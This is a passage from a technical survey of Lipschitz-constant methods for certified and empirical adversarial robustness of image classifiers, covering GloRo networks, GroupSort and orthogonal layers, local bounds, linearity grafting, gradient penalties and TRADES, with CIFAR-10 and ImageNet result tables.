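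The factor √2 is specific to the ℓ2 norm. Gouk and Hospedales (2020), in *Optimising Network Architectures for Provable Adversarial Robustness*, replaced it with 2^(1/q) for a general ℓp norm, where ℓq is the dual norm. The factor is 2 for ℓ∞, because every logit can then change by the full amount, and 1 for ℓ1. They also gave each class its own subnetwork, so that each subnetwork had a simpler task and could have a smaller Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the proven upper bound on the error rate from 53.7% to 48.5% for ℓ2 perturbations of 4/255. The bound holds with 95% confidence for the overall error rate on new images.

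### GloRo networks and the extra class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, turned the certificate into an additional output. Their GloRo networks have one more class than the data, written ⊥, which stands for "not certified". Suppose that the network predicts class j and that K_i is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of logit i. For a chosen radius ε, the extra class receives the score

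z_⊥(x) = the maximum, over all classes i ≠ j, of z_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)ε.

Moving the input by at most ε can raise the logit of a rival class i by at most K_i·ε and lower the logit of the leading class j by at most K_j·ε. The formula for z_⊥ adds both amounts to each rival's logit and takes the largest result. If z_j is still higher than z_⊥, no class can overtake j within the ball, and the prediction is certified. Otherwise, ⊥ has the highest logit and the network abstains.

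In the two-unit network, each logit has constant 3. With ε = 1, the extra class scores 0 + (3 + 3)·1 = 6, which ties with the leading logit, so the certificate just fails. This formula adds the worst cases for the two logits, but no single perturbation can produce both in full. Raising z₂ and lowering z₁ require movement in perpendicular directions, and a step of length 1 cannot move a full unit in each. Leino and colleagues therefore also give a version that uses the Lipschitz constant of the difference z_j − z_i. Here that constant is 3√2, so the extra class scores 4.24, which is below the leading logit, and the input is certified.

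GloRo can be trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Because the label ⊥ is never correct, the loss penalises the network whenever it misclassifies an input or cannot certify its prediction. Lipschitz-margin training raises the logits of all incorrect classes, including those that could not overtake the correct class under an allowed perturbation, whereas GloRo leaves these logits unchanged and adds a single score for the class closest to overtaking the predicted one.

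A GloRo network built with radius ε/2 also never gives different ordinary labels to two inputs within ε of each other. The midpoint between the inputs is within ε/2 of both, so if the network certifies both inputs, its underlying prediction at the midpoint must match both labels. The labels are therefore the same.

A global constant depends on the steepest place anywhere in the input space, but Leino and colleagues prove that, in principle, if local constants can certify a finite set of images, some function's global constant can certify them too. Suppose that the local constants of a two-class network certify every image in the set at radius ε. The balls of radius ε around images of different classes cannot then overlap, so these images are more than 2ε apart. Assign every point in space the class of its nearest image. Let g(x) be the distance from x to the nearest border between the two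 classes, positive on one side and negative on the other. Then g has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and every image is more than ε from the border, so the global constant certifies them all. However, the construction uses the images themselves, so it gives no assurance about new images or about what training will find.

In practice, training tightened the global bound. For the CIFAR-10 network the upper bound was 15.8, and a search found a lower bound of 11.0, so the computed value was at most 1.44 times the true constant. Certification is also fast, because the global bound is the same for every input. The whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds, compared with 42 minutes for a method that bounds the outputs by solving a relaxed optimisation problem. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each image and certifies the majority answer with high probability, took more than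 ten hours, but it certified 64.2% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, compared with 58.4% using the global bound.

### What norm-limited ReLU networks cannot represent

Both training methods bound L by the product of the layers' norms. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, showed that a limit on this product also restricts which functions a ReLU network can represent. They first saw the problem when they trained a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST and penalised the product of its two layers' norms. Beyond a certain point, a stronger penalty reduced accuracy without enlarging the certified region. The same happened on the training images, so the network was underfitting. Adding layers helped only a little.

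Their main example is the absolute value, which never has a slope steeper than 1. A ReLU network can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and the second has an ℓ∞ norm of 2, so the product is 2. Huster and colleagues prove that no ReLU network can represent |x| with a smaller product. Their proof adds the sizes of all the changes in a function's slope along a line to the absolute slopes at the two far ends. For the function x, the total is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The slope of |x| jumps from −1 to 1, so its total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. A ReLU cannot increase this total, and a weighted sum of units can increase it only in proportion to the absolute weights. A network with a product bound of k therefore has a total of at most 2k, so representing |x| requires k to be at least 2. The sine function also has slopes of at most 1, but they keep changing along the whole line,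 so its total is infinite and no network with a finite bound can approximate it everywhere.

This proof applies to ℓ∞. Huster and colleagues extend it to ℓ2 using an inequality between the two matrix norms that does not always hold. For example, a column with entries 1 and 1 has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 but a spectral norm of √2. The conclusion is still right. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves a version for ℓ2 by following the gradient through the network.

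Backpropagation computes the gradient from the last layer to the first, multiplying it by the transposed weights at each layer and zeroing the entries for inactive units at each ReLU. If every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, neither step can increase the gradient's norm. A network can therefore represent a function with slope 1 almost everywhere, such as |x|, only if every step preserves that norm exactly. A ReLU layer does this only when all the units that affect the output are active, which makes the network linear and so unable to represent |x|. Anil and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to any non-decreasing activation that acts on each unit separately and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, including the sigmoid and tanh.

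They also saw the effect in trained networks. When they limited an MNIST network to a Lipschitz constant of 10, the ReLU version only reached slopes of about 8. As they tightened the limit, more units stayed on. In the worst case, about 10% of the units were on for every training image, so those units acted linearly on the training data.

### GroupSort and orthogonal layers

As a remedy, Anil and colleagues propose an activation called GroupSort, which divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin because it puts the larger value first and the smaller second. Sorting keeps every value and never increases the distance between two lists of numbers, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

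MaxMin turns the pair (−1, 2) into (2, −1), while the ReLU turns it into (0, 2). Suppose the gradient arriving from the next layer is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Because MaxMin swapped the two values, it swaps the gradient's entries back and passes on (0.8, 0.6), also of length 1. The ReLU passes on (0, 0.8), which has length 0.8. Ten such reductions in a row would leave the gradient with about a tenth of its original length.

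MaxMin can also represent the absolute value within the limit. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, and MaxMin sorts this pair into (|x|, −|x|)/√2. The last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Both layers have spectral norm 1, so the product of the norms is 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant of the absolute value.

The weights must preserve the gradient as well. A spectral norm of 1 limits only the direction that the layer stretches most, and the gradient may shrink in the others. Anil and colleagues therefore make the matrices orthonormal, so that all the singular values are 1. They prove that this loses nothing for a function whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. To find an orthonormal matrix close to W they use Björck's algorithm, which in its simplest form repeats the step

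W ← W + ½·W(I − WᵀW).

Each step changes a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999 over four steps. The procedure is the Parseval correction with β = ½ instead of 0.0003, repeated until it converges. Anil and colleagues used two or three steps for each pass during training and at least 15 at the end, because the guarantee depends on the final matrices.

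Anil and colleagues compared what networks with different activations could represent by training them to approximate high-dimensional cones of slope 1, a task on which the best possible score is 1. With 512 inputs and seven layers, the ReLU network scored 0.49, the MaxMin network scored 0.88, and a network that sorted each whole layer at once scored 1.00. They also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a closed and bounded region, provided that the weights after the first layer are bounded in the ℓ∞ norm. The proof combines networks by stacking their first layers and taking the maximum or minimum of their outputs. It fails in ℓ2, where stacking two matrices of norm 1 can produce a matrix of norm √2, and they left that case open.

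Their certified results on MNIST need more caution. The paper treats a margin above Lε/2 as proof of safety against ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε, but the margin must exceed 2Lε. For example, the classifier with logits x and −x has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a margin of 2 at x = 1, yet a perturbation of size 1 produces a tie.

### Orthogonal convolutions and residual layers

*A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, 2021) compares three ways to build orthogonal convolutions for image classifiers. Block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP) applies Björck's algorithm. The other two start with a skew-symmetric matrix A, one whose transpose is −A. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) use the matrix exponential exp(A), and the Cayley method uses (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). Both formulas give an orthogonal matrix for any skew-symmetric A, so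 training can change A without losing orthogonality.

For the 2 × 2 matrix A with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), the exponential is a rotation by one radian, about 57 degrees, and the Cayley formula gives a rotation by 90 degrees. SOC computes the exponential by adding only the first terms of an infinite series, so its matrices are slightly inexact. Luo and colleagues point out that the Cayley formula cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, which rules out a rotation by exactly 180 degrees.

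Meunier and colleagues propose a different layer that needs no orthogonal weights:

x ↦ x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

The layer takes a gradient descent step on a convex function, and a short enough step of this kind cannot move two points further apart. To check this, let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The layer's Jacobian is I − (2/‖W‖²)WᵀDW. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the Jacobian are between −1 and 1.

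With one input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. The ReLU can therefore represent the absolute value with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The limitation that Huster and colleagues found comes from using the ReLU with a bound that multiplies the constants of separate layers, and it disappears when the bound treats the ReLU and the weights on either side as one unit. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that a family of residual networks of this kind can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

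### Training with local bounds

A global bound includes every unit, even those that no perturbation of the given image could switch on. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, remove such units from the calculation. For each unit, they compute an interval that contains every value it can take within the ball of radius ε around the image. If a ReLU's input stays below zero throughout the ball, its output is always zero, so they delete the unit's row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. They then multiply the spectral norms of the remaining matrices. Deleting rows or columns can't increase a spectral norm, so the local bound is never looser than the global one.

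At the input (2, −0.2), the second hidden unit of the two-unit network stays off for all perturbations shorter than 0.2. Deleting that unit leaves one matrix with norm 3 and one with norm 1, so the Lipschitz bound falls from 9 to 3. At ε = 36/255, or about 0.14, the margin needed for a certificate falls from 1.80 to 0.60.

Huang and colleagues also cap each ReLU at a learned threshold, so its output is constant when its input is above the threshold as well as when it is negative. They add a loss term that encourages units to stay in one of these flat regions. They tested their bounds with GloRo and with box constrained propagation (BCP), an earlier method that combines a global Lipschitz bound with interval bounds on the units' values. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for an eight-layer network at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

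| Training | Activation | Clean | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-margin training | ReLU | 63.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 |
| GloRo | ReLU | 70.7 | 63.8 | 49.3 |
| GloRo with local bounds | ReLU | 76.4 | 69.2 | 51.3 |
| BCP | ReLU | 65.7 | 60.8 | 51.3 |
| BCP with local bounds | ReLU | 70.7 | 64.8 | 54.3 |
| GloRo | MaxMin | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 |
| Cayley layers | MaxMin | 75.3 | 67.7 | 59.2 |
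| BCP with local bounds | MaxMin | 77.4 | 70.4 | 60.7 |

Local bounds raised the ReLU networks' certified accuracy by two to three points and their clean accuracy by five to six. Replacing ReLU with MaxMin in GloRo raised certified accuracy by nine points, so the activation mattered more than the choice between global and local bounds. Most of the benefit of local bounds came from using them during training. When Huang and colleagues applied their bound to a BCP network that had already been trained, its certified accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 51.8%.

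The local calculation takes more computation, because the reduced matrices differ from image to image and each needs its own power iteration. This matters less at test time, when only 13.8% of the images needed it. The global bound had already certified 51.0%, and the other 35.2% were ruled out because the network misclassified them or PGD found an adversarial example.

When training used two rounds of power iteration from a random start, the network reached 69.0% accuracy under PGD but only 0.5% certified accuracy. This method underestimated the norms, so the network was trained towards certificates that did not hold under the correct norms. Starting each calculation from the vector saved in the previous pass over the data fixed this without adding rounds.

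### Linearity grafting

For ℓ∞ perturbations, many certificates come from a verifier, a program that bounds the network's outputs directly instead of dividing a margin by a Lipschitz constant. Unstable units, whose inputs can be positive or negative within the ball, are the difficult ones. If a ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 3, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines, and at an input of 0 the upper line gives 0.75, while the true output is 0. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer. A verifier can remove them by treating the positive and negative cases separately, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of unstable units.

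Linearity grafting replaces some unstable ReLUs with linear functions, which need no approximation, with learned slopes and intercepts. The original 2022 method chose unstable units that seemed unimportant. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, instead choose units with wide intervals and large outgoing weights, since these contribute most to the error in the next layer. They start from an adversarially trained network, graft the chosen units and continue the adversarial training. An optional slope loss pushes the remaining unstable units towards being always on or always off.

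The table below gives their results, in per cent, for one CIFAR-10 architecture at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Interval bound propagation (IBP) trains the network on the worst outputs that its units' intervals allow. The last two rows show more recent certified training methods.

| Training | Clean | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 80.1 | 63.0 | 36.7 |
| Adversarial, grafting and slope loss | 71.1 | 56.4 | 52.0 |
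| IBP | 61.5 | 51.8 | 49.5 |
| MTL-IBP | 71.5 | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| CTBench | 71.0 | 61.1 | 58.3 |

Grafting made the network easier to verify, raising certified accuracy by 15 points, but lowered accuracy under PGD attack by almost 7 points. The two recent certified training methods did better on both measures but took about three hours, compared with 39 minutes for grafting without the slope loss.

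Han and Kim attribute the gain to a fall in the local ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant from 65.95 to 16.63. They state as a lemma that replacing an unstable ReLU with a line of slope at most 1 cannot increase this constant. This is false for the exact constant, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always zero, but replacing the first term with x gives a function with constant 1. The claim is more plausible for a computed bound that adds up the units' contributions without letting them cancel. Their choice of units made little difference. Grafting the units with the lowest scores instead of the highest gave a constant of 17.49 and a certified accuracy of 51.7%. The verifier ran on 1,000 images, so the drop from 52.0% is three images.

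### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

In the ℓ2 comparison, the highest certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 is 60.7% at 36/255, with 77.4% clean accuracy. In the ℓ∞ comparison, it is 58.3% at 2/255, with 71.0% clean accuracy. The ℓ2 results date from 2021 and the ℓ∞ comparison from 2025, so neither is a record for late 2026. Both groups trained on the datasets' own images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Huang and colleagues reached 23.4% certified accuracy at 36/255, with 36.9% clean accuracy and 33.3% accuracy under PGD. Meunier and colleagues wrote in 2021 that randomised methods were the only certified defence available for the full ImageNet.

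An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is less than a third of the usual 0.5, and it covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to 0.65/255, less than one brightness step. Certified accuracy at 36/255 therefore can't be compared with published robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 or an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The fairest comparison is with the same network's accuracy under an attack of the same size.

For the best ℓ2 network of Huang and colleagues, PGD left 70.4% of the images correctly classified and the certificate covered 60.7%, so the robustness of 9.7% is undecided. An experiment by Leino and colleagues helps estimate how much of such a gap a tighter global bound could close. When they replaced the upper bound in their CIFAR-10 network with the steepest slope they had found, the share of images that passed the certification test rose from 58% to 64%. Because that slope is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant,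 even the exact global constant could certify at most 64%. PGD accuracy was 69.2%, so at least five points of the gap must have another cause, such as the use of one constant for all images or the weakness of the attack.

Comparisons between different networks also reflect the accuracy lost by making a network provably robust. In Han and Kim's table, the best certified network has 61.1% accuracy under PGD, against 63.0% for the adversarially trained network. Its clean accuracy is nine points lower, but its proved accuracy is 58.3% rather than 36.7%. Larger networks benefit more from adversarial training but are much harder to verify. A network with 17 million parameters reached 74.1% under PGD, but the verifier, limited to 300 seconds per image, could certify only 0.2%. The network's true robust accuracy could lie almost anywhere between those two figures.

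## Training for smoothness near the data

A bound on a whole network's Lipschitz constant also covers regions of the input space that contain no images. Several methods instead penalise steep slopes only at or near the training images, so the network's output can still change quickly elsewhere. These methods give no robustness certificate, because a penalty at certain points does not limit the slope between them.

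### Slopes at the training images

The certified radius that Hein and Andriushchenko proved depends on the gradient of the difference between two logits. Their cross-Lipschitz penalty shrinks those gradients at the n training images x_i. With K classes, training minimises

average loss + λ · (1/(nK²)) Σ_i Σ_{l,m} ‖∇z_l(x_i) − ∇z_m(x_i)‖²,

where the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. The penalty uses differences because adding the same function to every logit changes neither the margin nor the predicted probabilities. In the two-unit network from the first section, the logits have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 0) at the input (2, −0.2), which gives a penalty of (9 + 9)/4 = 4.5. If both gradients were (3, 0), the penalty would be zero, although the first logit would be just as steep.

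For a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units trained on MNIST, the penalty increased both the certified radius and the size of the perturbation that an attack needed. Accuracy was similar to or better than that of networks trained with weight decay or dropout (switching off random units during training). On CIFAR-10, the certified radius did not clearly improve. For a 32-layer residual network, which was too deep for the certificate, the penalty made the necessary perturbation two to three times larger, but it slightly lowered accuracy and made training 10 times slower. The attack used a linear approximation of the network, so it may have overestimated robustness where the network curves sharply.

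### The gradient penalty as approximate adversarial training

A cheaper option is to penalise the gradient of the loss, which is a single function however many classes there are. This penalty also follows from adversarial training, which minimises the average of the highest loss ℓ(x + δ) over all perturbations with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. For a smooth loss, Taylor's theorem gives

ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x) + terms of order ‖δ‖².

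Only the middle term matters for a small perturbation. By the definition of the dual norm, written ‖·‖_*, its largest value is ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖_*, and so

max ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖_*.

Adversarial training with small perturbations approximately adds the norm of the loss's input gradient to the loss, with weight ε, the limit on perturbation size. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) proves this for one-step adversarial training. If the gradient is (3, −4) and the ℓ∞ limit is 0.01, the perturbation (0.01, −0.01) raises the loss by about 0.07, which is 0.01 times the gradient's ℓ1 norm of 7.

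Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, penalise the squared norm instead:

ℓ(x) + (λ/2)‖∇ℓ(x)‖_*².

This version replaces the fixed limit on δ with a term ‖δ‖²/(2λ) subtracted from the loss. To first order, the best perturbation then has length λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖_*. It raises the loss by λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖_*², and the subtracted term is half that amount, which leaves the penalty above.

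Training on either penalty normally requires double backpropagation, which differentiates the loss with respect to the image and then the result with respect to the weights. Finlay and Oberman avoid this by taking a step of length h = 0.01 in the steepest direction and dividing the change in loss by h. With this shortcut, an ImageNet network took 33 hours to train on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training.

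They tested their CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with four attacks: PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, the Boundary attack and LogBarrier. The Boundary attack uses no gradients, and LogBarrier does not depend on local information alone. For each image, they counted the smallest successful perturbation found by any of the four. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ℓ∞ perturbations.

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
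|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6 | 75.1 | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as better than a gradient penalty by about 5 points. For perturbations of size 8/255, that is true only of the network trained with the smaller perturbations. The network trained at 8/255 was 13 points more robust at that size than the best network with a gradient penalty, but its clean accuracy was 7 points lower.

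### A flat point beside a steep slope

The Taylor approximation can fail completely in a ReLU network. Suppose that the margin along one input direction is

m(x) = 1 − 100·ReLU(x − 0.01),

and that a training image lies at x = 0. The slope there is zero, so the gradient penalty is zero too. The margin stays at 1 until x = 0.01, then drops steeply and reaches zero at x = 0.02. The local Lipschitz constant within a distance of 0.03 is 100. Finlay and Oberman's finite step doesn't help in this case, because a zero gradient has no steepest direction and their method then takes no step.

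They account for such slopes with a quantity ω(ε), the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation within distance ε. If every loss below ℓ₀ means a correct prediction, then no perturbation of length ε can succeed when

ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖_* + ω(ε) < ℓ₀.

If the loss in the example is the negative of the margin, then ℓ₀ = 0, the loss at the image is −1, and the gradient there is zero. The condition holds for ε = 0.015, where ω is 0.5, but fails for ε = 0.03, where ω is 2. A small gradient is therefore sufficient only if the loss is also nearly linear.

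Nobody can compute ω exactly for a realistic network, so Finlay and Oberman estimated it from samples. The estimates were sometimes too low. For the network with λ = 1, they implied an error rate of at most 55.3% at 8/255, but the attacks produced an error rate of 58.7%.

The kink in the ReLU also makes the penalty less useful for training. In the example, the slope at x = 0 is zero wherever the kink lies to the right of the image, so the penalty does not push the kink further away. Softplus, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βt)), is a smooth version of the ReLU. If softplus with β = 200 replaces the ReLU above, the slope at x = 0 is −11.9 and becomes flatter as the steep region moves away. The penalty can then act on a steep region that is near the image but not at it.

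### Smooth activations on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested whether the choice of activation had limited the effectiveness of gradient penalties. They replaced the ReLUs in an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a smooth activation, GELU or SiLU, and trained each version with a gradient penalty or with three-step PGD adversarial training. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, and all figures are in per cent.

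| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, robust | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9 | 6.8 | 59.5 | 31.6 |
| GELU | 60.3 | 30.0 | 59.3 | 32.6 |
| SiLU | 61.8 | 30.6 | 60.6 | 33.4 |

Switching from ReLU to GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty but only one point with adversarial training. The ReLU network's clean accuracy also collapsed, so its main problem was that it could not learn the task under so strong a penalty, rather than that its gradients were small at the data points but large nearby. Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks did not collapse, which suggests that the strength of the penalty and the training method also matter. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks needed a small initial learning rate and an optimiser that adapts its step sizes.

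Their main experiment used a Swin Transformer, an image classifier with smooth activations, and the loss

0.8·ℓ(x) + 1.2·(ε/σ)·‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁,

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 is there because the network receives pixel values divided by their standard deviation. The penalty's weight relative to the loss is 1.5 times what the first-order approximation gives. The network reached 51.6% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher, at 77.8% against 77.2%. At 1/255 the gap in robust accuracy was only 0.4 points, as one would expect of an approximation that is best for small perturbations. Each training step took 63% as long as a step of adversarial training.

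AutoAttack includes an attack that does not use gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain these results. They are strong evidence that a penalty computed only at clean images can produce most of the robustness that adversarial training does.

Robustness may depend on more than the size of the gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a network so that the gradient of a class's logit resembled a map of the image's edges. Its robust accuracy was 35.0%, compared with zero for ordinary training. The loss did not restrict the gradient's length, though the gradients may have become shorter anyway.

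### Penalties at the worst neighbour

Another way to deal with hidden slopes is to search for them during training. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure how far the loss departs from a straight line:

γ(ε, x) = the maximum, over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

This resembles ω but refers to one image and counts departures in both directions. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation δ can change the loss by at most |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x). Local linearity regularisation penalises both parts:

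ℓ(x) + λ·γ(ε, x) + μ·|δ′·∇ℓ(x)|,

where δ′ is the perturbation at which the straight line fits worst. A few gradient steps find an approximate δ′. In the one-dimensional example, γ is 2 for ε = 0.03, so the penalty would be large if the search reached the steep region.

Qin and colleagues arrived at this penalty by examining adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, γ was around 10 when they trained with one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 when they trained with four or more. The loss of the networks trained on weak attacks was so nonlinear that a short search could not find the adversarial examples. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) applies a similar penalty to one-step adversarial training to prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks while still resisting the one-step attack.

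TRADES compares the network's predictions instead of its losses. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error rate under attack into the natural error, which is the share of images the network already misclassifies, and the boundary error, which is the share it classifies correctly but which an allowed perturbation can change. TRADES has a term for each:

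ℓ(x) + β · the maximum, over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, of KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x)).

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities at x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists are equal and grows as they become more different. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes how x′ is found in practice with a few projected gradient steps. If the probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) at an image and (0.6, 0.4) at its worst neighbour, the divergence is 0.31, even though the predicted class is the same. The second term encourages consistency without using the correct label, so only the first term trains the network for accuracy.

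A small TRADES penalty does not imply a small Lipschitz constant for the logits, because the logits can change a lot while the probabilities barely change. For example, if one class's logit lead over another falls from 20 to 10, its probability falls by less than 0.0001.

Qin and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with each method, using softplus activations, and attacked it with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Their weak attack takes 20 signed-gradient steps, and their strongest attack targets each wrong class separately. CURE is an earlier method that penalises the curvature of the loss. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

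| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strong attack | Very strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.1 | 56.8 | 54.0 | 48.8 |
| CURE | 84.3 | 48.6 | 47.3 | 45.4 |
| TRADES | 87.4 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| Local linearity | 86.8 | 54.2 | 53.0 | 51.1 |

Adversarial training ranked first under the weak attack but lost 8 points under the strongest one and fell to third. Local linearity regularisation lost 3 points and TRADES lost 2. TRADES had a final error rate of 50.5%, with 12.6 points from natural error and 37.9 from boundary error, so most of its failures were still on images it had classified correctly before the attack.

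On ImageNet, local linearity regularisation reached 47% accuracy against perturbations of 4/255 and trained five times faster than adversarial training. Qin and colleagues tested only the first 1,000 images, and the work predates AutoAttack.

### Estimated constants and measured robustness

None of these results includes a Lipschitz constant for the trained network. Finlay and colleagues reported estimates of it together with robustness. They trained networks to minimise

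the average loss + ε · the average of ‖∇ℓ(x)‖_* + λ · the maximum of ‖∇ℓ(x)‖_*.

The average gradient term came from one-step adversarial training, and the maximum was taken over each small batch of training images. Some networks had an extra layer that limited the logits with the function t·tanh(z/t), where t is a learned number.

Their empirical Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of the network's Jacobian at any CIFAR-10 test image, with ℓ2 for the input and ℓ∞ for the output. It was 13.70 for an undefended 34-layer network and 1.32 for the network with all the defences. They compared these values with the data's own constant, 0.36, which they calculated from pairs of training images with different labels. One-hot labels for different classes always differ by 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, so the data's constant is 1 divided by the smallest distance between two images of different classes, and that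 distance is about 2.75.

The defences also made the network harder to attack, raising the median ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example from 0.09 to 0.56. Finlay and colleagues tried seven attacks, including the Boundary attack on 1,000 images, and reported results for PGD because it was the strongest in both norms. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Any adversarial training or maximum penalty applied to these networks used the ℓ2 norm.

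| Training | Empirical constant | Clean | Median ℓ2 distance | ℓ2 0.1 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.70 | 95.9 | 0.09 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Maximum penalty | 3.22 | 95.7 | 0.21 | 80.9 | 0.0 |
| Tanh layer | 5.87 | 96.0 | 0.34 | 76.0 | 26.7 |
| Maximum penalty and tanh layer | 0.96 | 95.8 | 0.33 | 80.4 | 27.5 |
| Adversarial | 5.22 | 96.4 | 0.30 | 86.5 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial and maximum penalty | 2.14 | 95.9 | 0.31 | 87.5 | 1.9 |
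| Adversarial and tanh layer | 2.40 | 96.2 | 0.61 | 87.3 | 37.6 |
| All three | 1.32 | 95.9 | 0.56 | 87.9 | 36.2 |

The fall from 13.70 to 1.32 came from three changes made together. Networks with lower constants were not always more robust. The network with the lowest constant, 0.96, had a median distance of 0.33, while the network with the highest median distance, 0.61, had a constant of 2.40. Using the maximum penalty alongside adversarial training and the tanh layer cut the constant by almost half but also reduced the median distance.

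The tanh layer had the largest effect at 8/255, where it raised the accuracy of an otherwise ordinary network from zero to 26.7%. It flattens large logits, which weakens the gradients that PGD follows, so some of this gain may be gradient masking. The Boundary attack was less effective, but this is only limited evidence against masking because the attack ran for just 5,000 iterations and AutoAttack did not yet exist.

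The comparison with 0.36 also doesn't show that the defended network's Lipschitz constant was within a factor of four of the data's. The figure of 1.32 is the steepest slope at the test images themselves, and the slope can be much steeper nearby, as in the one-dimensional example, where it was zero at the image and 100 beside it. The products of layer norms give upper bounds on the constant, but for these networks they were between 10¹² and 10²³, so they rule out almost nothing. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, acknowledge that the largest gradient over the training data may greatly underestimate the true constant.

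### A target slope for prototype classifiers

In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) penalise slopes between each training image and a random neighbour. A prototype classifier stores an example of each class and gives an input the class of the nearest one. Here, a network φ first converts each image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and the classifier compares distances between embeddings. If the nearest prototype of a wrong class is 2r further away than the nearest correct one, moving the embedding by less than r cannot change the prediction. If φ also has a local Lipschitz constant of at most L around the image, perturbing the image by less than r/L cannot change the prediction.

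To encourage a chosen L, Khan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each training image x_i to make a neighbour y_i, and minimise

ordinary loss + λ Σ_i max(0, ‖φ(x_i) − φ(y_i)‖² − L²‖x_i − y_i‖²).

The penalty is zero for any pair that φ stretches by a factor of L or less. It takes less compute than adversarial training because it requires no search for a worst neighbour.

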